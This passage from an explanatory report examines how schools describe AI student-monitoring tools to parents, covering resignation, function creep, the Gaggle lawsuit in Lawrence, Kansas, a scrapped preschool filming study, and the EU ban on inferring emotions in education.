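Reassurance can also backfire. Brandimarte and colleagues cite earlier research in which privacy assurances made people less willing to reveal information. A mother who sees her son's writing record as a homework tool might start to worry when the school promises never to use it to accuse him. The promise may still be worth making, especially to parents who already have that fear.

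### Informed but resigned

Some people understand how an organisation uses their data, dislike it and do nothing. Draper and Turow (2019), in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, use "digital resignation" to describe how people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They consider this a rational response to surveillance and argue that companies' routine practices encourage it.

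Their article is theoretical, so it has no sample or effect size, but survey evidence suggests the feeling is common. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans resigned to giving up personal data, study finds*, more than half of Americans did not want to lose control over their information but believed they already had. The survey also found that people who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to exchange their data for discounts. Knowing more may have made them feel that refusing was pointless, but people who often use such discounts may also learn more about how they work.

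In polls of parents, resignation would be hard to distinguish from approval. A father who tells CDT that he is "somewhat comfortable" with monitoring may like it, or he may have already decided that his family's data is no longer private. A survey could help separate the two by asking parents whether they would turn the monitoring off if it took one click and had no consequences for their child.

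The theory is about companies and their customers, and parents may feel less powerless with a school because they can speak to the principal or vote for a different school board. English parents in the government workshops also trusted schools far more than technology companies. But changing schools is usually harder for a family than giving up a discount is for a customer.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) argues, based on an online field experiment, that people who say they value privacy still give it up because they are uncertain about the risk. Someone who can't tell what will happen to her data has no clear reason to refuse a small benefit.

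The two explanations suggest different remedies. If parents accept monitoring because they are uncertain, a school can help by telling them how often alerts are wrong and what happens afterwards. If they are resigned, the same facts may only confirm their worries, unless the school also gives them a way to refuse monitoring or correct mistakes.

### When an explanation is likeliest to help

No experiment has compared all these situations, so any advice to schools is partly a guess. Explanation is probably most promising when a parent has a specific worry that the school can answer truthfully. Suppose a teacher sees that a boy pasted two paragraphs into his essay, and his mother fears he will be punished. The school tells her that pasting isn't proof of cheating, that the teacher will look at his notes before deciding anything, and that he can explain where the text came from. It also offers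 her the full writing record.

This explanation addresses the procedure, which seemed to help Kizilcec's disappointed learners. It is short but doesn't hide the evidence. It also gives the boy something to do, so his mother has less reason to feel resigned. Whether it works still depends on what the teacher does next.

A general email in September would probably reassure fewer people, because most parents have no particular problem for it to solve. The school should send it anyway, so that parents don't first hear about the software from a newspaper or after it flags their child. One or two plain sentences with a link to the details would suit both parents who want to know everything and those who would stop reading a longer email.

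If parents object to the practice itself, better wording is unlikely to help much. A mother who learns that alerts can bring the police to her door at night may understand the system perfectly and fear it more than before. The school could change who responds to alerts, or defend the policy and accept that she disagrees.

To find out whether an explanation worked, schools should therefore test what parents understood as well as ask how they feel. They could ask parents who reads an alert, whether a flag can lead to punishment and how to challenge a mistake. If parents are calmer but get these answers wrong, the explanation did not inform them.

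## When the tool is used for more than parents were told

A school might truthfully tell parents in September that a program looks for signs of suicide. By March, an assistant principal might be using the same program to find out who has been insulting a teacher. This is called function creep, which means using data or a tool for purposes other than the one first stated. The school has already paid for the software and stored the messages, so a new use may not require a purchase, a vote or a letter to parents.

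Function creep, the use of a tool beyond its stated purpose, limits what explaining that purpose can do. In Study 4 by Schlund and Zitek, people felt freer when they read that an algorithm would only give them feedback, but the employer was imaginary and could not later use the algorithm for anything else. Parents have good reason to feel relieved by a school's explanation only while the school keeps to it. If they find out that it hasn't, they also have a reason to distrust its next explanation.

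The recipient of the data can change too. In 2025, 17% of teachers told Laird and colleagues that their school or district shared student data, such as grades, attendance and discipline records, with immigration enforcement. Teachers may not know for certain what their district shares. Schools keep attendance records to run the school, and few parents would expect immigration officers to read them.

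### Safety software and discipline

CDT's *Hidden Harms*, which summarises survey research from 2022, found that parents and students supported monitoring most when it was meant to stop students from harming themselves or others. But 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had flagged students for disciplinary action. Only 54% said the school had used it to refer students to a counsellor or another qualified adult.

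CDT also asked these teachers what the monitoring was for. The most common answer was to find out whether a student had broken the rules (70%). Fewer teachers said it was to identify a mental health crisis (47%) or a student who might endanger others (45%).

These are percentages of teachers, so they don't measure how many alerts led to punishment. A teacher at a school with one detention and 40 counselling referrals could be counted in both figures. Teachers also hear about detentions more easily than about counselling, which is usually confidential. CDT's definition of monitoring includes software that lets a teacher see students' screens, so some punished students may have been watching videos in class, and their school may have openly bought the software to catch that.

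The survey can't prove that schools commonly used monitoring for more than they had told parents, because it didn't record what each school had told them. A school that uses monitoring to enforce its rules hasn't changed the tool's purpose if it announced that use. But parents who support monitoring because they imagine it preventing a suicide often support something different from what their child's school does.

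Later surveys have found fewer consequences for students. In 2022, 44% of teachers said monitoring had led to police contact, compared with 24% in 2024. In 2024, 49% said a student had got into trouble, but this can't be compared directly with the earlier 78% because CDT had asked about "disciplinary action" in 2022. In 2025, Laird and colleagues found that the consequences had mostly stabilised or slightly decreased. Still, 39% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it continued outside school hours, and 29% said it covered students' personal devices.

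### Parents whose children were flagged

*Beyond the Screen* (Thakur, Grant-Chapman and Laird, 2023) reports on CDT's interviews with 20 parents of public high school students. All had direct experience of monitoring, which they saw as positive, negative or both. The interviews can't show how often monitoring goes wrong, but they show what parents object to when it affects their own child.

In ten of the interviews, the software had flagged content that the school considered inappropriate, often on banned sites such as YouTube. Six cases involved bullying or harassment, and two involved possible self-harm. So at most about half of the incidents concerned the dangers that schools usually cite to justify monitoring. One boy was researching an essay on the Defense of Marriage Act, a former federal law against recognising same-sex marriages, when the school told him that some of his material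 was inappropriate. His parent looked at it and found nothing objectionable.

Another parent was first told that the police were coming because someone was bullying their son. When the agents arrived, they admitted that they had come about his online post on social injustice.

Parents of bullied children appreciated the software, although some were unhappy with how the school handled the case. In general, parents were most supportive of monitoring that directed students to mental health support. They wanted schools to make four changes:

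- explain who is involved in the monitoring, what it covers, what triggers a flag and how the school uses alerts, before anything happens
- stop using it for minor misbehaviour, outside school hours or on personal accounts
- find out the context before escalating an alert, and avoid calling the police when the school can deal with it
- involve parents in choosing the software and in decisions about their own child

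The first of these four is a request for a better explanation, which a clearer letter to parents would provide. The other three would require the school to use the software differently.

### The dispute in Lawrence, Kansas

Lawrence's schools bought Gaggle in August 2023 for about $162,000. Officials presented it as protection against self-harm, bullying and violence, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district soon will have software that uses AI*. School board member Ronald Gordon-Ross said, "We're not going through and reading everyone's email."

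Lawrence Public Schools' *Gaggle Safety Management System*, a page of questions and answers, gave families a fuller description. Safety was still the main reason, but the first answer added that Gaggle helps ensure students follow the acceptable use policy and the code of conduct, so a careful reader could have noticed this second purpose. The district also said that Gaggle does not censor students' work. It answered the question of whether parents could opt out by saying that it owned the devices and accounts and could monitor all activity on them.

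The software went live on 20 November 2023. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students’ computer use has ‘inundated’ district* reports that within weeks the software had detected 408 items of concern and sent staff 188 alerts, only nine of them in the most urgent category. Minor violations such as swearing didn't trigger an alert, but the system kept data on them "in case future review is necessary". Such a review could be for almost anything, which leaves room for function creep.

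Staff also called students from a photography class to the principal's office because Gaggle had detected suspected nudity. The software had automatically deleted the photos from their school accounts, and the students had to use their own copies to show that it was a false alarm, according to Lurye. One student told reporters that security guards took her out of class and that the questioning was at first "very formal and very accusatory". The picture showed two girls in tank tops, according to an account in the AI Incident Database. According to the students' lawsuit, the school did not discipline the others it called in that day.

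Student journalists objected that the software could expose their sources to school officials. Yona reports in *Gag-gling Their Freedom of Speech* that a lawyer from the Kansas Association of School Boards told them their complaints "lacked merit" and suggested they write in Microsoft 365 instead. The district later said in court that any student could use Microsoft 365 without monitoring. That option gave students some privacy but weakened the safety argument for monitoring, since a student planning to hurt someone could use it too.

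In spring 2024 the district agreed to exempt journalism students from Gaggle. That summer the school board renewed the contract, and journalism adviser Barbara Tholen told the board that administrators were "no longer trusted adults but are perceived as spies", according to *School board renews AI surveillance software* (2024) in the student newspaper, The Budget.

Nine current and former students sued in August 2025. They argued that the monitoring violated their rights to free speech and protection from unreasonable searches, and that the school district had never honoured the exemption. They also asked for an emergency order to protect the newspaper's coverage of the lawsuit. Judge Kathryn Vratil denied the request, finding no exceptional circumstances and noting that the school district had already withdrawn a ban on publication (U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, *Memorandum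 and Order*, 2025).

In October 2025 the superintendent told the court, "The School District has stopped using Gaggle to monitor students". This was true, but Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that the district had replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, and did not tell the court. The school board hadn't voted on the change. A parent who read only the superintendent's statement could easily have concluded that the monitoring had ended.

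The Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents* describes the district's defence. The district admits that it did not publicly announce the new software. It argues that federal law permits the monitoring and may require it, and that students can't reasonably expect privacy on platforms the school owns. It also denies restricting speech, saying the programs "merely flagged and temporarily quarantined" material. Officials say the monitoring has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and a former superintendent believed it had saved lives.

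In April 2026, Vratil dismissed the claims against the school board and two administrators, as well as the claims by students who had already graduated. But she let the constitutional claims against the district continue, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She found that, apart from changing vendors, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior".

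The students have already won a related dispute about transparency. The district took months to answer student journalists' requests for records about the new software. The superintendent blamed concerns about student privacy, the size of the requests and uncertainty about the lawsuit. In June 2026, Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and cited evidence that officials were focused on managing public perception, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. In July she ordered the district to pay $113,480 in fees and costs. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself was lawful. The jury trial is due to start in January 2027 (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

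The Lawrence district mentioned its conduct rules from the start, and few of the disputed flags seem to have led to discipline, so this isn't simply a case of a school promising safety and then using the software to punish students. Parents could rely less on how the software was run than on its stated purpose. It removed some students' work even though it officially didn't censor it, the exemption depended on officials keeping their word, and the district changed vendors without telling anyone.

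### A plan to film preschools

In 2026, researchers at the University of Washington planned to have preschool teachers wear cameras. Their *Parent/Guardian Permission Form* told parents that the researchers wanted to understand children's everyday learning and develop AI tools to assess the quality of classroom interaction. They would film for up to 150 minutes in a morning, on up to four mornings in a month, and children's routines would stay the same.

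The learning purpose was plausible, since teachers would receive a written summary of their teaching. The researchers also promised not to post the videos online or use them for marketing. But the form listed uses including, "but not limited to", conference presentations, demonstration videos and a restricted dataset for other researchers. After removing identifying details, the team could also pass the information to other researchers without asking parents again. Parents could withdraw their child at any time, but it might be impossible to remove recordings already used to train an AI model.

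Even before filming began, the plan allowed for function creep. Parents couldn't know everything they were agreeing to, because the researchers hadn't decided on all the uses.

A parent and the university also disagree about whether families had to opt in or opt out. The form asked for permission, but in 404 Media's *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI*, the parent says she understood the plan as opt-out. The university replied that a class could take part only if every child's parents gave permission. A single refusal would exclude the whole class, which protects a child whose parents object but could lead families who want to take part to pressure those parents.

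Landymore reports in *Parents Explode in Fury at School’s Plan to Constantly Film Their Children* that one parent was troubled by the use of her child's likeness in "unknown AI tools". She also doubted that families could give informed consent, because many at the school weren't native English speakers and the form came only in English. Education researcher Faith Boninger wanted to know who would receive the data, how long they would keep it and who was paying for the research.

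The university ended the study and told 404 Media that it was responding to early feedback from parents, according to PetaPixel's *Plan For Teachers to Record Children For AI Training Purposes Scrapped*. It added that ending a study this early is not unusual. Nobody has published how many parents complained, so we can't tell from this case what most of them thought, but an educational purpose isn't always enough to reassure parents. A narrower form might have done better, though some parents may have rejected any plan to film small children for AI.

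### Making a stated purpose binding

A school can make its stated purpose more reliable by committing to things others can check. The wording in this table is invented.

| Commitment | What the school could write | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| No disciplinary use | "We will not use a flag, or anything we find because of it, to punish a student." | A detention based on a flagged message |
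| Deletion dates | "We delete false alarms after 30 days and all other alerts after a year." | A two-year-old alert in a student's file |
| Opt-in | "We use the attention tracker only if you say yes, and will ask again before using it for anything else." | Tracking a child whose parents never replied |
| Published error rates | "Each July we publish the number of alerts and how many were false alarms." | No report in July |
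| Outside audit | "An auditor we don't control checks these promises every year and publishes the result." | An audit that only the school can read |

A ban on disciplinary use should bind the school as well as the vendor, because Gaggle (2025) promises to use students' personal information only for safety "Unless a school official expressly instructs otherwise". However, if the software finds that a boy has been threatening a classmate for weeks, the victim's parents may reasonably want the school to punish him. The school could still act on evidence that the victim brings forward herself, but some bullies would go unpunished.

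Deleting data is one of the few reliable protections against function creep, because nobody can reuse a record that no longer exists. But a family may need the record to challenge a mistake. A school could let parents ask for a copy before it deletes anything.

When parents opt in to monitoring for a named purpose, the school has to ask them again if the purpose changes. Opt-in consent works only if a child can refuse without losing much. Gaggle argues against opting out of school technology because the student would be at an extreme disadvantage compared with classmates. During the pandemic, the ACLU of Southern California objected to a district's requirement that students use Gaggle for remote lessons. Under that requirement, a family couldn't refuse monitoring and still attend.

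Publishing error rates would be a big change for districts that have never checked their monitoring software, and those districts can't honestly tell parents that it is fair. MuckRock's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497* shows that when someone asked the Lawrence district for records of efforts to check Gaggle's software for effectiveness or bias, the district replied that it had no records on validating bias and passed the request to Gaggle.

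An outside auditor could compare the list of alerts with the school's discipline records. If 300 students set off alerts and the school suspended 12 of them within a week, the auditor would look at what evidence the school used in those 12 cases. The auditor would have to read sensitive material. A small district might struggle to pay for the work, but several districts could share an auditor.

None of this helps much if breaking a promise has no consequences. The school could agree in advance that, if it breaks one, it will cancel any punishment based on the flag and tell the parents what went wrong. No study has tested whether such commitments reassure parents more than a plain statement of purpose, but they would give parents better reason to feel reassured.

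### Threats of violence or suicide

A school can't ignore a message about bringing a gun to class, even if it promised not to use flags against students. A promise that would require this is irresponsible, and probably no principal would keep it.

Suicide alerts are the easier case because phoning a parent or finding a counsellor isn't a punishment, so a school could still do either under a ban on disciplinary use. Requiring parents to opt in would conflict with these alerts, though, because the school wouldn't monitor a student whose parents never replied.

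If an alert involves violence, the school may have to search a bag, send a student home or call the police, and it can tell parents about this exception beforehand. One parent interviewed for CDT wanted something similar, with student privacy protected except in cases of "extreme student safety concerns". Austin ISD's *Gaggle Student Safety Device Monitoring* already tells families that reviewers may forward an alert to the district's police dispatch. Parents may dislike this, but they have been told about it before an officer calls.

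Such an exception might cover few alerts. In the first weeks in Lawrence, nine alerts, about 5% of the total, were in the most urgent category, which also included drug abuse and harassment. If the same were true elsewhere, a school could keep its promise in at least 95% of cases. But a few weeks in one district are a poor guide, and a less urgent alert can turn out to be serious.

Deciding what counts as a threat is harder. In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee, whose friends had teased her about her tan by calling her Mexican, joked in a chat with them about killing all Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle's software flagged the joke, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school hadn't used the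 software as intended and that he wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment".

Her message would fall under almost any written exception for threats to kill. A better rule would also require someone to speak to the student and read the whole conversation before calling the police, unless the danger seems immediate. But Tennessee had just passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a school there can't promise parents that it will look into the context first. It can only tell them about the law, preferably in words a 13-year-old would also understand.

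The list of exceptions can also grow. A school that first makes exceptions for guns and suicide might add drugs after an overdose, then vaping. Each addition may be sensible, but together they could bring back the use that the school had ruled out. Requiring a public vote and a new notice for each addition would at least let parents see this happening, though it wouldn't prevent it.

### Whether lower fear is the right goal

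Suppose two schools use identical software, and both sometimes punish students for what it finds. One describes it as a safety tool in a warm, well-written letter, and the other sends a blunt notice. The letter may well leave parents calmer and more accepting, but it doesn't make their children safer or the monitoring more justified. Whether it is justified depends on what it achieves, what harm it does and whether something less intrusive would work as well.

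Telling parents about the monitoring in advance doesn't settle these disputes either. The school district in Marana, Arizona, warned families that it scanned all student email and that objectionable messages could lead to discipline. It then punished a student for something he had written at home, outside school hours, and had not sent to anyone, according to the *Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiffs’ Opposition* (2025). The district had done roughly what it said it would, but his parents sued over whether it should. The district argues that writing on a school device or account counts as speech on campus, where schools have more power to punish it. EFF, a digital rights group that supports the family, replies that this would leave students with no escape from monitoring.

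But unfounded fear can harm children. A mother who wrongly believes that a writing tool reports her son for cheating may forbid him to use it, and he then loses feedback that could have helped him. Some parents CDT interviewed were glad that software had noticed someone bullying their child. The Washington study ended early, so nobody will find out whether it would have improved teaching. Correcting a false belief in cases like these isn't manipulation, even if the school also benefits.

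Both arguments are sound because they are about different fears. A school should try to reduce fear of things it doesn't do, but if parents fear something it does do, it should either stop or defend the practice. One way to tell which fear parents have is to ask whether they would still accept the monitoring after reading a year of anonymised alerts and what followed each one. If the school would be reluctant to show parents that record, a reassuring letter is the wrong remedy. Even if most parents would accept the monitoring, that wouldn't justify serious harm to a few children, such as outing a student as gay.

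### The European ban on inferring emotions

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in education and the workplace. Elsewhere, the Act generally allows such systems but requires organisations to inform the people exposed to them, among other duties. Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the stricter rule. The systems are unreliable, partly because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and students and workers have much less power than the institutions that would monitor them. Neither parental consent nor a developmental purpose lifts the ban.

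The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, and for large companies the limit is the higher of the two. Each country decides how far it will fine public bodies, which may include state schools.

There is an exception for medical and safety reasons. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission interprets this narrowly and says it doesn't cover a system meant to detect depression or burnout in schools. A broader interpretation could have created a large loophole, since American vendors sell most monitoring as a safety measure. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final interpretation is up to the courts.

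The Commission also limits the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing rhythm. Software that reads a student's face to see whether she is bored is therefore illegal in a European school, but software that scans her diary for signs of despair is not covered, because it analyses what she wrote. The ban also doesn't cover an exam program that tracks her eyes only to check where she is looking. Parents might find the diary scan the most intrusive of the three, but they still have to rely on data protection law and on what the school tells them about it.
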